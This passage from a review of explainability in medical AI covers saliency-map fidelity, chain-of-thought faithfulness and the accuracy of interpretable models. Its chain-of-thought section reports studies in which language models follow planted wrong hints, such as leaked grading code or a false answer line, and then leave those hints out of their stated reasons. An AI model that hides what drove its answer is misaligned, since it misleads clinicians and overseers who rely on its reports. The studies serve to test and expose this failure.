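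Overlap can also be much higher than the chest X-ray studies suggest. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that on 912 CT images, the area shared by the Grad-CAM map and the radiologists' outline of the lesion averaged 72% of the area covered by either. The few lesions that the maps missed were mostly very small or faint.

### Different methods, same prediction

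For the old man with a fever, SHAP attributes 20 points to the fever, while LIME can attribute 30. The Australian intensive care staff faced a similar conflict between two explanations of one alert.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) applied LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++ to three networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. It compared the resulting maps with pathologists' markings on 2,847 images, using only cancers that the networks had correctly detected.

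To test fidelity, Costa da Silva took the pixels that each method ranked highest, replaced them with the image's average colour in 100 steps, and recorded how far the predicted probability of cancer fell. A bigger fall suggests that the method had found pixels the network relied on.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Average fall in probability (all networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
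| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME with square patches | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ came closest to the pathologists, but SHAP did best on fidelity, so choosing the map that looks right to an expert can mean choosing a less faithful one. The difference in overlap between the two methods is uncertain, because the study's confidence intervals were clearly separate but its significance test showed no difference. The fidelity test also has a weakness, because it uses images with patches of flat colour, which are unlike the networks' training images.

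The maps also differed from each other. Costa da Silva compared them with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if two highlighted areas are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The coefficient ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and LIME with square patches, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME. If two maps highlight areas of equal size, 0.52 means that nearly half of each area lies outside the other. The study compared maps only on images that the networks got right, not on their errors, where a pathologist would most need a reliable explanation.

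Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, say that researchers widely use heat maps for whole pathology slides to check models but have barely investigated whether the maps are valid. Costa da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight, and treating those regions as high-confidence. This would remove some of the quirks of individual methods. But methods can agree for a bad reason, such as all favouring the dark outlines of large nuclei, and a pathologist would find that kind of map convincing.

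## Written reasons from language models

A large language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences, whereas a separate program has to calculate a SHAP value or a heat map. The model produces text one short piece at a time, computing each piece from the question and everything it has written so far. Many recent models write a long series of working steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the user a shorter answer.

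Suppose a doctor gives such a model the notes of a patient who is breathless, has chest pain and a swollen calf, and has just taken a long flight. The referral letter ends with "?PE", meaning that a colleague suspects a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The model outputs the same diagnosis and lists the flight and the swollen calf as its reasons.

The model's written reasons may be a record of the steps that produced its answer, since text it writes before the answer becomes part of its input and can affect the answer. But the model may instead have taken the diagnosis from the letter and then written reasons to justify it. The doctor can't tell which happened by reading carefully, because the text can be identical in both cases. If the model adds a link to a guideline on blood clots, the doctor can also check that reference, whether or not the model relied on it.

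*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a faithful record requires (faithfulness is the usual word for fidelity in research on language models). Each stated step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on those steps and not on something else, and the text must include every critical factor, though not every calculation. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer from the model's.

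Many researchers assume that a language model's written chain of thought is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, then checked the medical ones by hand. Of 35 medical papers, 14 based their method or safety argument on this assumption.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasons mention the hint.

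Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their chains of thought in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion. In a hospital, a hint is more likely to be a senior colleague's opinion than a stolen answer.

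Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A clinician who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. The rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young's main figure, 69.7%, came from using another language model as judge, while a second method gave 82.6%.

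A later test from Redwood Research, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that did so most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. How often a model followed a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed a user's suggestion that "I think the answer is (X)", but it followed what looked like leaked grading code much more often. The author, who had an automated system run the experiments, was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

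All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct. If that holds for referral letters, a doctor might take the model's agreement with a correct "?PE" as an independent second opinion when the letter partly prompted it. However, these cases are harder to judge because a model that follows a correct hint may also have had other good reasons for its answer. The newest commercial models show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which may have omitted some acknowledgements.

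*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses tests on three small models to argue that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the hint "?PE" only tipped a close decision, and the flight and the calf also counted, then the model's reasons are incomplete but not false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. They also discuss the view that a model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, in which case those steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. Both points are fair, but the doctor still needs to know about the omitted hint, because it affects how much to rely on the model's agreement.

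Other evidence doesn't depend on planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", so the reasoning behind at least one answer must have been wrong.

### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It then added a false hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

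| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

A model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat such a line as information from the user, so failing to mention the line is more worrying than following it. All three models now have successors, and these percentages may not hold for current models. The Redwood test suggests the problem has persisted, but it used general questions with different hints.

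Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model for up to five reasons, each with a quotation from the question. They blanked out the quotations one at a time, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They take this as likely evidence that the reasons were unfaithful, which seems too strong. A doctor who suspected a clot because of the flight, the calf and the breathlessness would probably still suspect one if any single finding were blanked out, even though all three had contributed. The researchers acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

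The same difficulty affects *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six mostly small or older models on 150 questions from the same source. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o-mini correctly linked a newborn's cleft palate, small jaw and heart defect to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It changed its answer when the heart defect was removed, but not when the cleft palate and small jaw were. Bolla and colleagues conclude that it had cited the facial features without using them. But the model also changed its answer when they reworded the question and kept every clinical fact, so a single change after a deletion is weak evidence that the model had used the deleted fact.

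Bolla and colleagues warn that agreement between models can be misleading too. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either cited. Differences in wording may partly explain this low overlap, because when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 13%.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) avoids much of the trouble with deletions in a test on recruitment to clinical trials. Language models rejected patients as unsuitable for a trial and gave reasons. The researchers then edited each record so that none of the stated reasons applied. If those were the real reasons, the patient should now qualify. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 59.5% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 65.0%, and a purpose-built matching system in 48.9%. In the other cases,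 the model either relied on a reason it hadn't stated or didn't respond to the change. Another language model checked the edited records and may have made mistakes, but this is still the most informative of the medical results, because a doctor who dealt with every stated objection would often find the patient still excluded.

All these studies compare outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

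### References the reader can check

Developers can also make a model's written reasons checkable without establishing how it reached its answer. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for heart disease built from several language-model agents. One agent proposes diagnoses, and two others suggest additions and corrections. The first agent then produces a final ranked list, giving findings from the patient's notes as reasons for each diagnosis.

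A fourth agent looks for references only after that. It rewrites each reason as a short medical claim and searches 109 guidelines and 10 textbooks, which the developers split into 800-word passages. A keyword search picks 20 passages, and the agent keeps those that support the claim. If it finds none, the screen shows "Not found".

In a published example, HeartAgent's first choice of diagnosis for a 66-year-old woman with kidney and heart problems was systemic amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs. One reason was her carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists. The agent found a textbook passage that lists this as an early sign of one type of amyloidosis. A cardiologist can read the passage, confirm the wrist problem in the notes, and consider whether that type fits the patient.

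Zhou and colleagues manually reviewed the references in 40 cases. The table shows the results for 571 reasons from one of their four tests.

| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference given | 381 | 31 | 412 |
| No reference given | 96 | 63 | 159 |

When HeartAgent gave a reference, it was right 92% of the time, but 31 of the 94 unsupported reasons also received one. Across all four tests, the system gave references for 39% of unsupported reasons. A missing reference was also a weak sign that a reason was unsupported, since 96 of the 159 reasons without one were sound. Many of these used different words from the textbooks. For example, the notes might give the area of a heart valve as 0.6 cm², where a guideline would say that the valve is narrowed.

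A genuine passage can also be poor evidence for a diagnosis. HeartAgent listed diabetic kidney disease as another possible diagnosis and, to support it, linked the protein in the woman's urine to a passage about drugs that slow the disease. The passage connects the protein to the disease, but it is about treatment and doesn't help a doctor decide whether diabetes caused the protein loss. A diagnosis can also be wrong even when its reference is correct. On records from a Boston hospital, HeartAgent scored 60% for agreement between its three leading diagnoses and those chosen by experts.

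### Rules that run without the language model

A language model can instead write the decision rules in advance and take no part in decisions about patients. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a statistical summary of the training data and had it list which features should matter medically, with suggested thresholds. The model then used this list to write a short Python program consisting of if-then rules or a points system.

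The software runs the program on the training patients and shows the language model a sample of the errors, including any that the model's latest edit introduced. The language model then makes another small edit, and the cycle repeats. The software keeps every version and then chooses the one that does best on separate validation patients. In one run, the first version correctly identified about 95% of the patients with the outcome but only about 15% of those without it, and later edits corrected most of this imbalance.

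The finished program is an interpretable model, with lines such as "if age is 65 or over and systolic blood pressure is below 90". The language model also adds a comment explaining each rule, but this is only a justification. The software checks that the program runs, not that the medical explanation is true.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on critical care records in which half the patients had the outcome, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of an Explainable Boosting Machine and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

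| Training patients | Written rules | Explainable Boosting Machine | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| 3,000 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

The rules did best with only ten training patients, when the language model's medical knowledge could make up for the lack of data. Training on more than 100 patients hardly improved them. In a second test, predicting depression from blood measurements, their accuracy with 1,000 training patients was 58.3%, compared with 63.3% for XGBoost. The researchers emphasise another measure, F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The rules had the highest F1 on the depression data with ten training patients, 0.623, but labelling every patient as depressed would have scored 0.667.

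The rules also output only yes or no, not a predicted risk, so a hospital that wanted fewer false alarms would have to change the rules instead of raising a threshold. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rules may become hard to read when there are many features, and they did not test whether clinicians could follow them.

### What a doctor can verify

The doctor with the breathless patient can check that the notes mention the flight and the swollen calf, that the guideline exists and matches the model's description, and that it applies to this patient. The doctor can make these checks even if the text doesn't record how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view, opposed to their own, that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching similar cases from its training data.

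The doctor can also run a small version of the hint test by deleting "?PE" from the letter and asking again in a new conversation. If the diagnosis changes, the colleague's guess may have swayed the model. Answers can also vary by chance, so repeating both versions a few times would help. Leaving the guess out from the start is simpler.

However, even several repeats would not show how the model weighed the findings, or whether it relied on something that nobody thought to remove. A doctor who checks every sentence may still overlook what is missing. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent text can omit critical alternatives, build on a false premise or sound more certain than it should. For example, a tear in the aorta can also begin with chest pain and breathlessness, but if the model doesn't mention it, the text won't prompt the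 doctor to look for one.

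## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The short program of rules that a language model wrote for critical care patients was less accurate than an additive model or boosted trees once there were at least 1,000 training patients. Many developers think that people must always give up accuracy to get a model they can read. If they are right, a hospital that insists on readable models will miss some patients whom an opaque model would have found.

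### The price of a simpler model

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, turn this expectation into something researchers can measure. Let $c(m)$ be the error of a model $m$, and let $L(m)$ be its complexity, such as the number of features in a point score or the number of splits in a decision tree. For a chosen limit $\ell$, the developer looks for the best model within it:

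$$\min_{m}\; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(m) \le \ell$$

Making a model more interpretable by tightening the limit on its size can reduce its accuracy. When doctors asked for a shorter version of the seizure score 2HELPS2B, for example, shortening it lowered the AUC by about 0.02.

A tighter limit on a model's complexity can never reduce the lowest possible error on the training data, because every model that meets it also meets the looser limit. It can reduce error on new patients, because a complex model has more freedom to fit the quirks of old records. An interpretable model may therefore be as accurate as a complex one on new patients, where accuracy matters, or even more accurate. The difference also depends on how tight the limit is. A score with six items and an additive model with 56 graphs both count as interpretable, but their accuracy can differ greatly.

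### Tables of patient data

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with simpler and more complex methods on both of their hospital datasets. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
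| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first for pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees for readmission. Its lead of 0.008 for pneumonia could be due to chance, since only roughly 470 patients in that test set died. Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from replacing straight lines with curves, and the pairs added only about 0.004.

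Logistic regression can be much less accurate than a neural network. In the 1990s, a project tried to predict pneumonia deaths with neural networks, and on one of its datasets the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the survivor as higher risk 14% of the time, and logistic regression did so 23% of the time. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused, the network's lead was only about 0.02, close to the additive model's gain over logistic regression two decades later. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients because nobody could check what else the network had learned. They knowingly accepted lower accuracy, but no one had tested whether a better interpretable model would have avoided the loss.

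Comparisons with hand-made scores have a similar weakness. At Yale, eCARTv5 outperformed NEWS, but partly because it used information that NEWS omits, which an interpretable model could also have used.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports a broader comparison on 40 datasets. Of these, 24 were real, from areas such as health, credit and marketing, and 16 were artificial tests of how well a method handles combinations of features. LightGBM, like XGBoost, is a program for building boosted trees. RuleFit extracts rules from many trees and adds up a small weighted selection of them. A lower rank is better.

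| Method | Mean rank, all 40 datasets | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean number of components, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 2.75 | 0.908 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 2.80 | 0.909 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 3.20 | 0.908 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 3.85 | 0.900 | 131 |
| Krishnamoorthy's method (two versions) | 3.85 and 4.55 | 0.898 and 0.900 | 120 and 122 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) ranked first overall, although LightGBM was very slightly ahead on the real data. But a model with more than 3,000 components is hard to call interpretable. A component is one cell in a lookup table for an EBM, and one endpoint of a tree for boosted trees. These counts are not quite equivalent, because neighbouring cells form a curve that a person can read at a glance, while the effect of age in boosted trees is scattered over many trees. Still, nobody could check 3,000 numbers one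 by one. The models with about 130 components lost roughly 0.01 of AUC on the real data. In this comparison, limiting a model to few components reduced its accuracy, but requiring it to be additive had almost no effect.

An additive model should lose more accuracy when risk depends on three or more features at once, since its pair terms cannot represent that. It can also miss a pair if neither feature predicts anything alone. Suppose patients do well if they have a gene variant and take a drug, or do neither, but badly if only one is true. An algorithm that looks for strong single features first may never test the combination. Krishnamoorthy's method looks for such pairs directly, and it beat all the others on artificial data built around them. The methods performed much more similarly on the real datasets, which suggests that such patterns rarely dominate in practice.

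*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers more datasets (216) but compares its 16 interpretable methods only with each other. It therefore cannot show how far they fall behind opaque models, but it can help a developer choose among them. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, EBMs did best, closely followed by a method that searches for a short formula. On the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, EBMs were slightly ahead, and the ranking of most of the others was not stable. The researchers tried to predict which method would do better from properties such as the number of patients and the balance of outcomes, but mostly failed for yes-or-no outcomes. A hospital that wants to predict a yes-or-no outcome such as death or readmission will therefore have to try several methods.

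A recent medical study supports the result for additive models. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) used US records of 50,356 patients to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. An EBM had an AUC of 0.647 and a simpler additive model had 0.645. Five other models, including a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, had AUCs from 0.619 to 0.646. All of these AUCs are poor, probably because the records lack important facts about the patients and their surgery, and more complex models could not make up for that.

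The fall-risk study at Johns Hopkins did find a gap in accuracy. With extra facts from the health record, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for Ganjkhanloo and colleagues' reweighted score. The researchers allowed the readable score no negative weights and no combinations of items, and they did not try an additive model with pairwise interactions. The difference of 0.03 therefore comes from keeping the nurses' form, and an additive model might have come closer to XGBoost. Since most of the labels came from nurses' preventive care, XGBoost's higher AUC may not mean that it predicts falls better.

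### Images, text and pretrained models

No comparison of image models matches the scale of Krishnamoorthy's. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. In medicine, concept bottleneck models graded knee X-rays slightly better than a standard network, but the mammogram model IAIA-BL was slightly worse than an opaque network at predicting malignancy, on a very small test set. In both cases a deep network still turned the pixels into findings or similarity scores, so these results measure only the effect on accuracy of making the last steps readable. A model whose whole calculation a radiologist could follow from the pixels up would probably lose far more accuracy.

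The tabular comparisons above do not include models that read free text, such as doctors' notes. A point score cannot use a note directly, so a person or another model must first turn it into features such as "lives alone". The final calculation may then be simple, but it misses whatever the features leave out, and if a language model extracts them, that step is opaque. Researchers would need to measure both the lost information and the lost transparency.

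Even for tables, newer opaque models may have reopened the accuracy gap with interpretable ones. Tabular foundation models are large networks that developers train in advance on many tables. Some can take a hospital's past cases as input and predict a new patient's outcome without further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a study in which one of them, TabPFN v2, outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Its successor, TabPFN 3, can handle a million. Caruana, Krishnamoorthy and Pigot all used older opaque methods for comparison, so the ties they found do not show that an EBM would match TabPFN. A gap may be especially likely for rare diseases, where hospitals have few cases and pretraining should help most.

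### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin claims that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not necessary, and that people believe in it on poor evidence. She does not claim that every readable model is as accurate as every opaque one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a well-known diagram in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the diagram was not based on data and that its axes had no scale. She also objects to comparing a modern neural network with a decision-tree algorithm from 1984.

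In one of her examples, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 that told entrants to build an opaque model of credit risk and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead, and it performed as well as the opaque ones. In another, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also prone to typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 questions will contain at least one mistake. This is less of a problem for a hospital score that takes its inputs directly from the health record.

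Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced, and fixing these significantly improved the predictions. The most accurate models in the project were still short ones, although in other cases developers could use a readable model to clean the data and then train an opaque one on it.

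Her theoretical argument is that a dataset usually allows many good models. Let $f^*$ be the most accurate model anyone has found, and collect every model that is nearly as good:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Researchers call the set of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set can contain very different models because data from a limited number of patients can't identify a single best one. Rudin reasons that if the set is large and varied, some of its models are probably close to a simple function, which will then be accurate too. As evidence that such sets are often large, she notes that random forests, neural networks and other methods frequently perform about equally well on the same data.

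The argument suggests that accurate simple models are likely, but does not guarantee them. A large set could consist entirely of complicated models, as it may when the inputs are raw pixels. Even if a simple model exists, people may not find it, because the search is computationally hard and, as Rudin concedes, many organisations lack staff with the training. Data from more patients may also show that a simple model is less accurate than the others, even if it once seemed as good. The readmission data are some evidence against this last concern, since the additive model still matched the accuracy of boosted trees after training on 195,901 patients.

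### Reliability before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of understanding that critics demand of AI. Doctors used aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on many women based on the persuasive theory that removing more of the breast would leave less cancer to return, but trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that doctors should first ask for careful tests of whether a system works, and that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk unless it brings them some other benefit.

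Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if there is good evidence that the model is reliable, even when no one can follow its calculation. They do not think this settles what the doctor should do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, focus on this gap between justified belief and justified action. For instance, a transplant team might be justified in believing a prediction that a patient will die within a year, but still owe the patient a reason for giving the heart to someone else.

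The comparison with drugs is helpful, but it sets a higher standard than most models meet. A randomised trial measures what happens to patients who take aspirin, whereas an AUC calculated from old records measures only how well a model ranks patients under the care they received. A model can have an excellent AUC and still cause harm, as in the hypothetical cancer centre that withheld treatment from the patients it would have helped. Aspirin is also the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with local habits of ordering tests. London's argument therefore gives much more support to an opaque model that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial than to one that has only a high AUC.

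In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to the charge that prioritising interpretability is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. An accurate model cannot help patients if doctors ignore its output. The strength of this argument depends on whether doctors use interpretable models better, which they may not do even if they prefer them.

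Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hospitals can validate a readable model as thoroughly as an opaque one, so they have to choose between reliability and readability only if the opaque model is more accurate. The two have often been equally accurate on tabular hospital data, and in those cases London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. If the opaque model is more accurate, Rudin's examples from credit and criminal justice do not show that a hospital should use the readable one anyway. The decision depends on how large the difference in accuracy is and how many patients it affects.

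### Measuring the gap in one hospital

The heart-transplant study by Pigot and colleagues is a good template for testing models. They trained their models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, adjusted the settings on those from 2017 to 2019, and tested the results on 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022. Testing on later patients is harder than testing on a random sample of the same records because medicine changes. The share of patients in intensive care before their transplant rose from 29.5% in the training years to 55.1% in the test years, after the rules for allocating hearts changed. A hospital that split its records at random would miss the effect of such a change.

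A hospital comparing models should give every method the same features and put similar effort into adjusting its settings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes an earlier comparison in which EBMs performed poorly, probably because the researchers had not allowed them any terms for pairs of features. A sensible comparison would include a short score, an additive model with pairs, boosted trees and a recent foundation model.

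The hospital should also decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Pigot and colleagues converted their opaque models into readable ones, and required each new model to keep more than 90% of the original's AUC above chance:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - 0.5 > 0.9\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} - 0.5)$$

They tested both models on the same patients and counted a conversion as successful only if the whole 95% confidence interval met the condition. All five conversions passed. When they shortened the models to between 5 and 11 terms, only two of the five passed, even after retraining, so shorter models again did worse.

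This rule is fairly lenient when the original model is good. If the original has an AUC of 0.94, the replacement needs only 0.896, so the Johns Hopkins score, at 0.91, would probably pass despite its visible gap. A hospital can get a more useful answer by counting patients at the threshold it will use. Net benefit does this by subtracting false alarms from true ones after giving each false alarm a weight:

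$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $p$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one true case. Suppose that among 1,000 patients an opaque model finds 82 true cases with 280 false alarms, and a readable one finds 80 with 290. Their net benefits are about 51 and 48 per 1,000 patients. Choosing the readable model would therefore be equivalent to missing about three more true cases per 1,000 patients with no change in false alarms. Clinicians can judge whether having a readable model is worth that loss.

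The comparison should also cover calibration and results for separate groups of patients. In the transplant study, every model ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients, by between 0.030 and 0.069 in AUC, so switching to a different type of model would not have solved the problem. The hospital should also find out why any model is more accurate. If the opaque model is more accurate because it makes better use of the hour at which doctors order tests, that advantage may disappear when doctors start ordering tests at different times.

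A hospital that buys a score can compare its accuracy with that of a free additive model on the same recent patients. Rudin has proposed requiring companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A hospital could already ask for those figures before signing a contract.

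## Using explanations to find a model's faults

The most accurate model available to a hospital may still have learned something dangerous. The best-known example is a pneumonia project from the 1990s, in which researchers chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network.

### The asthma rule

The project's goal was to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of its methods, a rule learner. A program generated many if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, high risk". A second program then kept the set of rules whose errors on the training patients were least serious in total. When the researchers counted a death among "low-risk" patients as 30 times worse than labelling a survivor high risk,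 the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk. Fifteen of them (1%) died, which was about the rate the project's doctors were willing to accept.

On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took this rule to the doctors at their next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Early, intensive treatment had made them less likely to die than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because the program predicted a low risk,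 they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

The neural network had learned from the same records, so the researchers assumed it had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but not what else needed correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive extra care and so look safe to send home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that anyone could see.

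Two decades later, the additive model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana later reported the same pattern for heart disease. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. The rule learner had not revealed the patterns other than asthma, so inspecting one model does not guarantee that another model trained on the same data is safe.

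The story is weaker evidence that opaque models hide their faults than is often claimed. Nobody reported checking the network for the asthma pattern, and the doctors' explanation was an informed guess. The researchers could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" for every test patient and seen whether the predicted risk fell. There were only 46 features, so they could have repeated this for each one, which might well have exposed the chest pain pattern too. This test would have missed faults that involve combinations of features, and some of the altered patients would have been unrealistic. The readable models still had an advantage, because the researchers found the asthma rule without looking for it.

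### Why the test set could not show it

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Asthma predicted survival among them as well, so using it made the model more accurate. The trouble is that the test measured one probability and the doctors needed another:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual care}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{treated at home})$$

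Here $x$ stands for all the patient information given to the model. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, as those in the test set did, but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated on the test set. A model that predicts 20% would be more useful for deciding whom to send home, but it would overestimate the risk fourfold on the test set.

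In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) acknowledge assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this assumption because their records covered only patients in hospital. A trial that sent patients home at random would have settled the question, but it would have been unethical.

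A second dataset included patients treated at home, but this only partly solved the problem. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it to predict death, certain admissions to intensive care and severe complications. At the threshold they chose, the neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those (1.3%) had one of these outcomes. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those (1.8%) had one, so the network looked at least as safe as the doctors. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The network would also have admitted 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home, three of whom had one of the outcomes.

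Testing the model in another hospital does not remove this difficulty. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) took a boosted-tree model that identifies pneumonia patients unlikely to deteriorate or die, and tested it without adjustment on records from a Boston hospital. Such a test can show whether the model still ranks patients well at a new hospital. But if both hospitals watch their frail patients more closely, the test can't show whether a "low-risk" patient would be safe with less care.

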